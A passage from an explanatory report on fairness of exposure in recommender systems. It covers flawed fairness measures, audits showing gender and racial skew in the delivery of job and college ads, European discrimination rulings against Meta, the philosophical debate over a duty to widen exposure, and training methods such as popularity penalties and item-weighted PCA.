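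In a large catalogue the range shrinks much further, because most items are irrelevant to the user and are not shown. Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 items, five of them relevant to a user, and the user's list of ten contains none of the five. The squared differences add up to about 5.0, and dividing by 10,000 gives an II-F of 0.0005. Someone who knew only the stated range would read that score as near-perfect fairness, even though the list missed every relevant item.

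Rampisela corrected II-F by rescaling it for each user so that the best achievable list scores 0 and the worst scores 1. On MovieLens 10M, the original scores were close to 0 for every model, while the rescaled scores were between 0.83 and 0.91. Some AI-F scores are also unreachable, but Rampisela could not correct the measure because no general formula gives its best and worst achievable scores.

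Rampisela did not test GG-F, but its formula has the same weakness. With a patience of 0.8, the exposures of all the places on a list add up to no more than 5, however long the list is. If every category held 2,000 films, the average exposure within a category could be at most 0.0025, and GG-F could not exceed about 0.000006. Wu and colleagues rescaled their scores to run from 0 to 1 across the systems they compared. The rescaled scores show how the systems rank, but not how far the best one is from the target.

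### Measures that disagree, and small groups

Rampisela also compared how different measures ranked eight sets of recommendations on each of four datasets. II-F ranked them much as accuracy measures such as NDCG did, with rank correlations of 0.57 or higher, where 1 means an identical order. AI-F agreed more with measures that ignore relevance and are based only on how evenly exposure is spread over items. A team that has already measured accuracy therefore learns little from II-F, and Rampisela recommends prioritizing measures less closely tied to accuracy.

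Small groups make a recommender look less fair than it is. Suppose a site shows each visitor one random job, which is equally likely to be high-paid or low-paid. Among ten women, the share who see a high-paid job will typically differ from one half by about 16 percentage points, and the squared difference averages 0.025. With 1,000 women, it averages 0.00025. An auditor who divides users by gender, age and ethnicity at once gets many small groups, and should compare the measured difference with what chance would produce.

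Large groups can hide differences between their members. In an example from Rampisela, two hand-picked groups of 11 and 901 users had average NDCG scores of 0.55 and 0.47. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone is equally well served, was 0.037 between the two groups but 0.446 across the 912 individuals. In tests with eight recommenders and three datasets, group scores tended to hide individual differences however Rampisela divided the users. These tests measured accuracy, but GG-F averages exposure over a group in the same way.

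## Who is shown which jobs: evidence from advertising and language models

Unlike the MovieLens and Last.fm datasets, advertising platforms report what people were shown. Anyone who buys an advertisement on Facebook can see how many people it reached, by age, gender and region. Outside researchers can therefore measure exposure on a live system, including exposure to ads for jobs, homes and college courses, where people who don't see an ad may miss an opportunity.

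Like a recommender, an advertising platform predicts who will respond to each item, but it also considers how much advertisers will pay. Each time a user opens a page, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) quotes Facebook's explanation that the ad with the highest "total value" wins. Total value combines the bid, the estimated rate at which people act on the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance.

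Suppose an employer bids 20 cents per click, and the platform predicts that 1 per cent of men and 1.2 per cent of women who see the ad will click on it. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth $2.00 per thousand views by men and $2.40 per thousand views by women. If rival advertisers offer $1.50 for men and $2.50 for women, only men will see the ad, although women are more likely to click on it.

A gender gap in who sees a job ad can arise in four ways. The advertiser may have aimed the ad at one gender, the platform may predict more clicks from one gender, one gender may cost more to reach, or more people of one gender may be qualified for the job.

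### A science-careers ad in 191 countries

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries offering information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They asked Facebook to show it to women and men aged 18 or over. Men saw it about 2.53 million times and women about 1.98 million times, so it was shown to men 28 per cent more often. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, at 45 per cent, and narrowest among those aged 18 to 24, at 15 per cent.

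The advertiser's targeting cannot explain this gap. A lack of interest among the women who saw the ad cannot explain it either, since they clicked on it more often than men did. Women were also more active on Facebook. In the United States, Facebook's planning tool listed 33 million women and 26 million men with an interest in science or engineering. The gap in the number of people reached did not vary significantly with four World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality, but this is a weak test because many countries had no data and the researchers grouped them with the low-scoring countries.

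Lambrecht and Tucker conclude that price is the most likely cause. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more to reach women than men, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. The premium was largest for women aged 25 to 44. At one online retailer, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart, which may be why shops can afford to pay more to reach women.

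The evidence that women cost more to reach is indirect. Lambrecht and Tucker paid 12.1 cents per click for both men and women. They point out that women could still have cost more to reach, because they set the same maximum bid for everyone and would have lost the more expensive auctions. They could not observe those lost auctions, and they call their result suggestive.

Another possible explanation is that the system aimed for equal numbers of clicks from women and men. It would then show the ad to fewer women, because they click more readily. Men clicked 3,570 times and women 3,507 times, and the totals were also close in most age groups. Lambrecht and Tucker looked for such balancing between age groups and found none, but that does not rule out balancing between genders.

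They repeated the test in the United States on three other platforms.

| Platform | Views by women | Views by men | Women's click rate | Men's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 1.98 million | 2.53 million | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| Google's display network | 26,817 | 38,000 | 1.71% | 0.97% |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 0.27% | 0.59% |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | Not reported | Not reported |

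Men saw the ad more often on every platform. On Instagram they also clicked more often, so predicted clicks may account for part of the gap there.

### Testing budget and content separately

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of price more directly by running the same Facebook ad for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 per cent of the people reached with the lowest budgets and less than 45 per cent with the highest. An employer with a small budget may therefore reach fewer women without intending to.

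They then kept the budget constant and varied the content, using one ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. When the ads contained only a link, men made up 48 per cent of the audience for bodybuilding and 40 per cent for cosmetics. Adding a headline and text made little difference. Adding a picture raised the share of men to more than 75 per cent for bodybuilding and cut it to less than 10 per cent for cosmetics. When the researchers swapped the pictures on ads that had been running for six and a half hours, the gender mix reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often women or men clicked.

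Such a quick reversal suggests that Facebook was classifying the pictures itself instead of waiting for users to react. To check, Ali and colleagues made pictures with stereotypically male or female subjects 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US adults, the audience was still about 60 per cent men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45 per cent men for the "female" ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so software must have classified the images and chosen who saw the ads accordingly.

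This finding also bears on the science-careers ad. Women clicked on it more often than men did, but those click rates do not show what Facebook predicted. The platform may have predicted from the ad's content that women would click less often.

Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job with the same audience, budget and running time. For each job they used five pictures: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene without people. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so they built an audience from North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They could then infer each viewer's race from the region where the ad was seen.

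In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent men and 72 per cent white for lumber job ads, 85 per cent women for supermarket cashier ads, and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver ads. Audiences for housing ads differed little by gender, but their share of Black users ranged from 51 to 72 per cent.

Every ad had the same target audience and ran at the same time, so targeting and differences in who was online cannot explain these results. But the ads were for different jobs, and Facebook could reply that more men than women want lumber jobs or are qualified for them.

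### Same qualifications, different employers

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) accounted for qualifications by advertising pairs of similar jobs at employers with different workforces.

| Job | Ad expected to reach more men | Ad expected to reach more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than 50% of drivers are women) |
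| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of sales jobs at jewellers) |

Imana and colleagues ran pairs of ads for jobs that require the same qualifications, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries. Differences in qualification therefore can't explain why the two ads in a pair would reach different proportions of women. The two ads ran at the same time, with neutral text and pictures, for an audience with roughly equal numbers of women and men. The researchers tested each pair on three separate audiences, on both Facebook and the professional network LinkedIn.

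On Facebook, all nine tests found a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine results was significant, and only narrowly. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result in nine tests would be 37 per cent.

The LinkedIn samples were small, however. In one delivery-driver test, the researchers could infer the gender of 474 people who saw the Domino's ad, of whom 49 per cent were women, and 426 who saw the Instacart ad, of whom 54 per cent were women. With samples of this size, a difference of less than about 6.5 percentage points is not statistically significant. The results suggest that LinkedIn's delivery was much less skewed than Facebook's, but they do not rule out a modest skew.

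Imana and colleagues also tested whether the advertiser's goal affected the skew. They had first asked Facebook to aim for "conversions", which means showing the ad to people likely to act on it. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gap narrowed for all three jobs but remained significant in seven of nine tests. The advertiser's goal can therefore add to the skew, but it did not cause all of it.

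Equally qualified men and women may not be equally interested in a job. Women may prefer grocery delivery to pizza delivery for reasons of their own, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. It may also have learned from past behaviour which employers attract women and repeated the pattern. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations because outsiders do not see the platform's predictions.

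### College ads and race

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) used the same approach to compare for-profit and public colleges in the United States. Black students make up 25 per cent of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14 per cent at public ones. The researchers matched three for-profit colleges with a high share of Black students to three public universities with a low share. All six offered online degrees, and nearly all admitted most applicants. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina.

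In the first round, the ads showed only a campus or a logo and used the same headline. The for-profit college's ad reached a higher proportion of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which more often showed Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones. The gap grew for every pair, and in one comparison between Strayer University and Colorado State University it rose from 7 to 11 percentage points.

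Imana and colleagues also advertised three private universities whose recruitment or marketing had drawn legal scrutiny. In one test, the ad for DeVry University reached an audience that was 52 per cent Black, compared with 44 per cent for a public university's ad. The difference in the Black share of the audience was significant for two of the three private universities.

In this case, the concern is that Black users see too many ads for for-profit colleges. Imana and colleagues cite research in which students at these colleges defaulted on loans more often and earned less than comparable students elsewhere. More exposure to a category can therefore leave a group worse off, and measures such as DEE, which quantify only the difference in exposure, do not show which group is disadvantaged.

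The four audits support different conclusions about the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Lambrecht and Tucker | Ali and colleagues | Imana and colleagues, jobs | Imana and colleagues, colleges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser's targeting | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Price of reaching a group | Probable cause | Affects delivery | Largely controlled for | Largely controlled for |
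| Predicted clicks | Possible, though women clicked more | Affect delivery | Possible cause | Possible cause |
| Differences in qualification | Not tested | Not ruled out | Ruled out | Largely controlled for |

The paired tests control for price only in part. They compare ads that face the same competitors, but the same competition can affect two ads differently. Suppose again that rivals offer $1.50 per thousand views for men and $2.50 for women. With a bid of 20 cents per click, an ad with a predicted click rate of 1.3 per cent for everyone is worth $2.60 per thousand views and reaches both genders. An ad with a predicted rate of 1 per cent for everyone is worth $2.00 and reaches only men. The ads reach different audiences even though neither predicted rate depends on gender.

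This is unlikely to explain all of the results for job ads, because the ad from the employer with more women would need to have the higher overall click rate for each of the three jobs.

### The US settlement

In 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over housing ads. Under the settlement, it introduced a Variance Reduction System in 2023, first for housing ads and later for employment and credit ads. According to Imana and colleagues' college audit, the system compares the gender or racial mix of an ad's viewers with the mix for all ads shown over the previous 30 days. If the two differ too much, it adjusts the bids Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. For example, if women accounted for 55 per cent of all ad views but only 40 per cent of a job ad's views, the system would try to win more auctions to show the ad to women.

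This is an exposure target. It would reduce a gap whatever the cause, whether that is the higher price of reaching women, a prediction that they will not click, or a real difference in interest. The system does not cover education ads, so it would not have reduced the gaps between the colleges.

Employers have limited ability to correct the imbalance themselves. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to balance who saw their ad by running a separate campaign for one gender, Facebook rejected the ad because its anti-discrimination rules did not allow job advertisers to exclude either gender.

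It is also unclear who is liable under US law. Employment law allows employers to prefer people with qualifications that a job requires, which is why Imana and colleagues controlled for qualifications in the job audit. They note that it is uncertain whether this law covers advertising platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms immunity for content that advertisers publish, but it may not protect them when their own algorithms cause the skew.

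### Two European decisions

The European cases began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which ran job ads in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to the Texas broadcaster KVIA. Facebook showed ads for mechanic jobs mostly to men and ads for preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. Women's rights organisations then filed complaints in the Netherlands and France.

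The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided the Dutch case on 18 February 2025. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the institute found Facebook reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains the legal reasoning. Showing job ads counts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, and the tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination that Meta failed to refute. The institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

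The French case came before the Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority that handles discrimination complaints. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) describes the case without naming the platform. Women made up 94 per cent of the people who saw an ad for a job in early childhood care, and men made up 85 per cent of those who saw an ad for a pilot. The authority concluded that these results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which French law defines as a seemingly neutral practice that could put some people at a particular disadvantage. It reasoned that both genders miss opportunities, but women may lose more if the jobs shown mainly to men pay better.

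Neither set of tests isolates a cause. A pilot needs a licence that a childcare worker does not, so differences in qualification could explain part of the French figures. The job audit by Imana and colleagues would have been better evidence on the role of qualifications. But once a complainant has established a presumption of indirect discrimination, the platform must rebut it, and only the platform can see its own predictions and bids.

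The Défenseur des droits recommended that the platform take steps within three months to make the delivery of job ads non-discriminatory. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) dates the decision to 10 October 2025 and reports that Meta rejected it in early November. The authority's decisions are not binding, but if a platform ignores a recommendation, the authority can order it to act by a deadline and, if that fails, publish a special report that names it. The annual report appeared in April 2026, after the three months had passed, but its account of the case mentions no response or further step.

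### Testing recommenders built on language models

A recommender built on a language model can associate a job with a gender without any auctions or click data, because the model's training text contains such associations. An auditor can test for this by sending the same request twice, changing only the stated gender, and comparing the suggestions. Because there are no rival bids and the applicant's qualifications stay the same, a consistent difference must come from how the system responds to the stated gender.

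A model can answer the same request differently each time, so the auditor has to repeat each request many times. Suppose a model suggests engineering in 40 per cent of its answers to men and 30 per cent of its answers to women. The auditor would need about 350 requests for each gender to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the auditor changes a first name instead of a stated gender, the result is harder to interpret, because a name can also suggest age, ethnicity or social class.

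The direction of the bias is hard to predict. The course recommender in *From Interests to Insights* reversed the usual stereotype about mathematics. But that result comes from one system tested in 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer models or job recommendations.

Changing a stated gender would also reveal little about a system such as Netflix's GenRec, which could infer gender from a member's viewing history. An auditor testing for this inference would have to change the history, but that would also change the evidence of what the member likes. The paired job ads avoided a similar problem with qualifications because the same people were eligible to see both ads.

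## When unequal exposure is unfair

An auditor can measure how much less often a course site shows science to women than to men, but that figure alone does not settle whether the difference is unfair. Some people argue that a platform has a duty to widen exposure, which means showing users kinds of items that their records give it no reason to show. The argument has four premises:

1. People can form a taste only for things they have encountered.
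2. A group's recorded preferences partly reflect earlier lack of encounter or social pressure.
3. The platform controls what its users encounter.
4. Missing some categories costs people something that matters.

Cho and colleagues use part of this argument to defend equal experience, saying that women may rate science low because of societal and cultural influences.

The four premises describe facts, so someone could accept them all and still deny the duty. The duty follows only if we add a moral principle, such as that whoever controls access to something important should not withhold it because of a record that earlier disadvantage helped to produce.

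### Do tastes depend on encounters?

The first premise is too strong. Someone can want to learn Japanese after hearing a friend talk about it, or know from a description that a film would be too violent for them. A more plausible premise is that people seldom look for things they do not know exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes a similar idea about jobs: people arguably have a meaningful opportunity to compete for a position only if they can know about the competition, so employers should publicise vacancies to a reasonable degree.

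This weaker premise supports a smaller duty. Recommending one physics course a month may be enough to let a student know that the university teaches physics, whereas showing women as many physics courses as men see could take several places on every list.

It is also unclear how much encountering an item changes a person's interests. A student learns little about studying physics from a course title, and she may see the title fifty times without becoming interested. Chaney and colleagues simulated users with fixed tastes, so their simulation could not test whether exposure creates new ones.

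### Preferences shaped by circumstances

The second premise draws on a long debate about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can have. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, starts from the fable of a fox that decides some grapes are sour because it cannot reach them. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. Elster asks why wants should be the test of justice if the available options have already shaped them.

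LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, explains how others have developed the idea of adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen objects to measuring wellbeing by happiness or satisfied desires, because someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can score well after learning to have "realistic" desires. Martha Nussbaum says people have adaptive preferences when injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit keeps them from wanting the things on her list of central capabilities (what everyone should be able to do and be). Serene Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions bad for their flourishing, and that we do not think they would have formed in good conditions.

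These definitions lead to different conclusions about a student who has never considered physics because nobody suggested it. She hasn't given up a wish she couldn't fulfil, so her preference is not adaptive in Elster's sense. Nussbaum's mention of ignorance and habit fits her better, if studying science belongs on the list. Khader's definition probably excludes her, because people can flourish without physics. A student who wanted to be an engineer, was ridiculed and then decided that engineering was dull would be close to Elster's fox. The two students could have identical records on a course site.

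Researchers disagree about how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that people's aspirations depended on their socio-economic background. Past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education did so. David Clark, writing about development studies, concluded that the evidence gives the idea only limited support. Burchardt's findings concern class and schooling, so they are weak evidence about gender differences in taste.

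Khader warns of three mistakes in diagnosing other people's preferences. An observer may mistake an external constraint for a psychological one, misread a trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in another culture or class. The designers of a course site could easily make the first mistake. If a mother avoids laboratory courses because they run in the evening and she has no childcare, showing her more of them will not help.

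Even a preference that adapted to circumstances may deserve respect. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes those worth pursuing from the rest. A woman who took up literature because her school taught no physics may be glad she did. To apply this test, a service would have to ask users whether they endorse the habits behind their clicks, because the clicks alone don't show it.

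Social pressure can also affect what people choose without changing what they would enjoy. Gheaus (2016), in *Gender and Distributive Justice*, points out that a working-class woman who wants to work in construction may face much more hostility there than she would as a cleaner. If she looks for cleaning jobs instead, a job site will record an interest in cleaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an effect earlier in life, when children do not see an occupation as a path "for someone like them" because few people of their gender or race succeed in it.

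These examples make it likely that records misrepresent what some people would choose in better conditions, but they do not show how large the effect is. Gheaus cites John Stuart Mill's observation that no society is free of gender norms, so nobody can find out how much of the difference between women's and men's behaviour is inborn. This is a problem both for anyone who takes women's low ratings of science as proof of a natural preference and for anyone who assumes that their ratings would match men's in a fair society.

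### How much a platform controls

A platform controls its own lists, but people also hear about things elsewhere. Suppose a student has three other sources, such as a teacher, a friend and a newspaper, and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of introducing her to physics. Together, they give her a 78 per cent chance of hearing about it. A recommender that also has a 40 per cent chance raises this to 87 per cent. For a student with no other source, the same recommender raises it from zero to 40 per cent.

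The platform's choices matter most to people who hear least about a category of items from other people. Those other people are rarely independent sources, since teachers and friends may share the stereotype that shaped the ratings.

Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, helps explain why some platforms may have more responsibility than others. A bottleneck is a stage, such as university admission, that people must get through to reach many later opportunities. Fishkin proposes creating more pathways to those opportunities. A site that lists nearly all the job vacancies in a town is close to a bottleneck, while people can find films through cinemas, friends and other services as well as a particular film service. A good search function provides another pathway, but only for people who know what to search for.

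### What people lose

Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from unequal exposure. Allocative harm is the loss of an economic opportunity, such as a job. Representational harm reinforces a stereotype, as when an advertising system places ads for arrest-record searches next to first names common among Black people. A course list with no science could harm women in both ways.

Whether the loss is an unfair loss of opportunity depends on what equality of opportunity requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy arranges the main views by how many obstacles they treat as unfair. The last column of the table applies each view to a physics course that a recommender never shows to women.

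| View | Requirement | The physics course |
|---|---|---|
| Thin formal equality | No law, formal exclusion or coercion keeps anyone out | Fair, because women may enrol |
| Formal equality with publicity | People are also able to know about the opportunity | Unfair if women have no other reasonable way to learn of the course |
| Meritocratic equality | Open competition selects the best qualified, without discrimination | Unfair if places are limited and qualified women miss the competition because of their gender |
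| Rawls's fair equality | People with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social class | Unfair, if we extend the rule to gender, when equally able and willing women have worse prospects |
| Luck egalitarianism | Only people's own responsible choices make some better off than others | Unfair if women who never had the choice end up worse off overall |

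The philosopher John Rawls accepts differences that come from people's willingness to make an effort, but critics point out that social background affects that willingness. A student who has never considered physics is not willing to work at it. On a narrow reading of Rawls, her lower chance of becoming a physicist is therefore fair, even if the reason she never considered physics is unfair.

Luck egalitarians compare people's overall prospects, so missing one subject is not unfair in itself if a student does equally well in another. None of the five views requires every group's list to contain the same share of every category.

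### The case for showing people what they choose

Opponents of the duty can accept that circumstances shape everyone's tastes. If that were enough to discount a preference, a service could disregard anything its users asked for. A woman who has taken twenty literature courses has given good evidence of what she likes, and recommending more respects her as an adult who can decide how to spend her time. Robeyns notes that the capability approach, which Sen and Nussbaum developed, also treats adults as agents by default, despite its concern with adaptive preferences.

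Group differences may also have causes other than discrimination. Radcliffe Richards (2014), in *Only X%*, criticises the common inference from "only x per cent of senior managers are women" to continuing discrimination against women. Some difference must cause the unequal outcomes, but it may lie in the groups themselves or in their circumstances. Anyone who blames discrimination has to rule out those explanations first. The same applies to a complaint that only 2 per cent of women's recommendations are science courses.

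Radcliffe Richards also argues that demanding equal outcomes conflicts with a more basic principle, which she finds in Mill. Under that principle, everyone's interests count equally, and nobody should bear a disadvantage that the accepted rules cannot justify. A recommender that enforced equal shares could replace a course that a woman would value with one she would value less, because of how other women have behaved.

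Requiring equal shares can also impose the taste of the service's staff on its users. Someone on the staff has to decide that the missing category is physics rather than philosophy, farming or religion, and may choose whatever people like themselves admire. The users who get that category in place of other recommendations have no say in the decision.

Finally, a service that corrects lists by gender has to record or guess each user's gender and treat it as a sign that something is missing from their list. A woman who studied physics for two years and disliked it would see physics courses because she is a woman, while a man with the same history would not. The correction would itself rely on a stereotype. The service also needs a rule for people who are neither women nor men. Yao and Huang use two genders for simplicity, and suggest that non-binary people could be grouped with women in their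 example.

### Replies

In *Sex, Culture, and Justice*, Chambers (2007) accepts that society influences all choices and doesn't treat this influence alone as a problem. Injustice is likely, on Chambers's account, when a socially influenced choice also puts the person who makes it at a disadvantage. Chambers criticises liberals for treating choice as a "normative transformer", meaning that an unjust inequality becomes just if the disadvantaged person chose it. By this standard, a preference for romantic films would raise little concern, but a habit of passing over well-paid jobs might. However, Chambers was writing about when the state should intervene, and a private film service doesn't have the state's powers or duties.

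Gheaus replies without questioning women's ability to choose. A woman can freely decide to have children, even if her upbringing encouraged it, and it can still be unfair that she has to give up her career to do so. The complaint is about the burdens that gender norms attach to her options. A recommender that never shows women a physics course adds to those burdens by making the course harder to find. But showing them the course would not make a hostile class more welcoming, so wider exposure removes only part of the unfairness.

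Gheaus also answers Radcliffe Richards, arguing that giving women and men an equal chance to compete would be enough only if justice were solely about competition and the rules were gender-neutral. Gheaus finds the first condition implausible and questions the second. Phillips (2004), in *Defending equality of outcome*, treats equal outcomes between groups as an indicator of equal opportunity between individuals. On this view, a large gap in exposure is a reason to investigate its cause, which is compatible with Radcliffe Richards's point that the gap does not prove discrimination.

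Ranking items by predicted ratings or clicks is also someone's choice, so an ordinary list is not neutral either. This weakens the objection that equal shares impose the planner's taste, but it does not make equal shares a better rule.

The objection to sorting users by gender applies to only some remedies. A service could occasionally show every user an item from outside their history without knowing anyone's gender. Users can skip these items, so the imposition is small, although each one takes a place from another item.

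These replies make a better case for giving people enough exposure to make an informed choice than for giving every group equal exposure. Once someone has seen several physics courses and skipped them, there is less reason to keep showing that person such courses.

### Where recommender researchers disagree

Yao and Huang reject equal average predictions and base their measures on equal opportunity, a condition from machine learning. It requires that, among people who would like an item, members of each group have the same chance of a positive prediction. This is much narrower than most philosophical views of the same name, because it applies regardless of how people's likes arose.

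Cho and colleagues favour equal experience because they do not take those likes as given. Yao and Huang also say that social and cultural influences steer women away from science, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Yao and Huang's approach suits a service better when it has good evidence that its ratings reflect informed choices, but Cho and colleagues have the stronger case when the ratings mostly reflect what people had a chance to try.

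Both papers define fairness mainly from the user's side. Burke, whose work Wu and colleagues build on, argues that fairness should also consider groups of people who supply the items. Wu and colleagues give the example of a job site that mostly recommends Black-owned businesses to Black jobseekers and white employers to white jobseekers. Even if every applicant saw suitable jobs and every employer found suitable staff, the site would still be segregating the labour market.

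The interests of different parties can also conflict. Adding a physics course to a list of ten removes another course, whose teacher then loses exposure. Wu and colleagues count people who never use the system among those it can affect, because a stereotype it spreads can harm them too.

### Film genres and school subjects

Suppose a film service shows women fewer action films than men. The stakes are low, most adults have seen enough action films to know whether they like them, and anyone can search for more. Supporters of a duty to widen exposure would therefore ask little of the service. Both they and their opponents would want it to find the women who do like action films, which requires better predictions rather than showing men and women the same share of action films.

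School subjects are different. Suppose a school's recommender suggests optional subjects to fourteen-year-olds, and few girls have shown an interest in computing because most have never tried it. Their records are weak evidence of what they would enjoy, and not taking the subject may close off later courses. The school does not need to prove discrimination before introducing them to computing, because showing pupils unfamiliar subjects is part of its job. The same applies to boys who are never recommended literature.

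A recommender also has less reason to defer to the preferences of a fourteen-year-old pupil, who is still forming them, than to those of a forty-year-old engineer choosing an evening class, who has had years to find out what she likes. If it used the same rule for both, it would depart too little from the pupil's preferences or too much from the engineer's.

### Job advertisements

Suppose a man and a woman have the same qualifications and search history, but a job site shows a well-paid vacancy only to the man. Both sides of the debate would object. The site's own aim of matching people with suitable jobs cannot justify the woman's disadvantage, so its recommendations violate the principle of impartiality that Radcliffe Richards defends.

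This suggests testing whether a person with the same history but from another group would get the same list. A recommender without access to gender always passes this test for gender, because identical histories produce identical lists. But it could still show women no well-paid jobs if social pressure had led them to search for other work. Passing the test therefore rules out only direct use of a person's group. That is enough for people who think direct use is the only kind of unfairness, but not for those who want to correct for the history itself.

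Unequal exposure can be unfair even when the predictions behind it are accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restaurant owner who has no racial prejudice but knows that racist customers will stay away if a waiter belongs to a minority. If attracting repeat customers counts as a qualification, the customers' prejudice makes minority applicants less qualified. Similarly, if employers ignore women's applications for certain jobs, a job site that learns from employers' replies will correctly predict that women have little chance of a reply, and will stop showing them those jobs.

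### Information on menopause

Equal exposure would be a poor aim for information on menopause. If a tenth of a health site's users need it and the site recommends it to everyone at the same rate, nine-tenths of those recommendations will go to people who don't need it.

A recommender that relies only on reading history could also serve users badly. A woman who has never read about menopause has shown no interest in it, and if she does not connect it with her symptoms, she will not search for it. This information matters enough to justify using age and gender, so a 48-year-old woman and a 48-year-old man with the same reading history should probably see different articles.

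The site would then fail the same-history test, which shows that it used a person's group and has to justify doing so. Here, a difference in medical need is a much stronger justification than a guess about taste. Targeting by age and gender will still miss some people who need the information, such as those with an early menopause, so the site should also make the information easy for anyone to find.

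### Music in a minority language

Suppose songs in a minority language make up 0.5 per cent of a music catalogue. Under equal experience, they would also make up 0.5 per cent of everyone's recommendations, or one song in 200. A speaker who wanted a quarter of her music to be in the language would get one such song in every 200 recommendations instead of 50. Someone who cares about minority tastes should therefore reject equal experience here and ask for accurate predictions, as Yao and Huang would.

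Accuracy is not enough for younger speakers who have never heard modern music in their language. They have no history from which a recommender could predict an interest in it, and if radio and shops ignore the language too, they may have few other ways to find this music. Musicians who sing in the language also have a stake in reaching them, so Burke's attention to suppliers matters here.

People who speak a language may like music in other languages just as much. If a service guessed from users' surnames that they spoke a language, and then filled their lists with music in that language, it would be stereotyping them. It could instead ask users which languages they would like to hear.

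## Ways to widen exposure and what they cost

A science course can be missing from a woman's recommendations because training shrank its score, the data hold few women's ratings of science, or ten other courses scored higher. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about the others. Some remedies train the model for wider exposure, for example with a penalty based on DEE or category coverage. Others give each user several vectors, or change which patterns the model favours, which data it learns from or how it turns scores into a list. Users can also act together to change the data.

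### Penalising the popularity pattern

Lin and colleagues, who found that the largest pattern in a model's predictions closely matches item popularity, add a penalty on the size of that pattern. Training then minimises

(usual prediction loss) + β × σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the table of predicted scores, also called its spectral norm, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Calculating σ₁ exactly at every step would be very slow. Because the largest pattern follows popularity, the researchers estimate it from each item's total predicted score across all users. With this shortcut, one pass through the MovieLens training data took 0.181 seconds, compared with 0.177 without the penalty and 649 with the exact calculation.

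In the 90/10 example, the majority's pattern has a singular value of 90 and the minority's has 10. If a model with room for both is trained to minimise squared error plus the penalty, with β = 1, σ₁ takes the value that minimises (90 − σ₁)² + σ₁², which is 45. The majority's scores for its own items fall from 1 to 0.5, while the minority's stay at 1. This would help a user with mixed tastes, because inflated scores for popular items would no longer push their niche favourites down the ranking. But a model with room for only one pattern would still leave out the minority's, because the majority's removes more error at any value of β.

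On an ordinary MovieLens test, the penalty raised NDCG from 0.357 to 0.386. In tests of this kind, it also beat five earlier corrections for popularity bias on four of five datasets. These scores are averages over all users, so they do not show whether people with niche tastes got better recommendations.

### Giving niche items more weight

Item-Weighted PCA, a method from Liu and colleagues, changes which patterns a low-rank model keeps. It gives each item *j* a weight wⱼ equal to 1 divided by the length of the item's column in the ratings table. If the table contains only ones and zeros, that length is the square root of the number of fans, so an item with 100 fans has a weight of 0.1 and an item with 4 fans has a weight of 0.5. The method then chooses the patterns that maximise

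Σⱼ wⱼ (xⱼ · x̂ⱼ)

where xⱼ is the item's column in the data and x̂ⱼ is its column in the low-rank copy.

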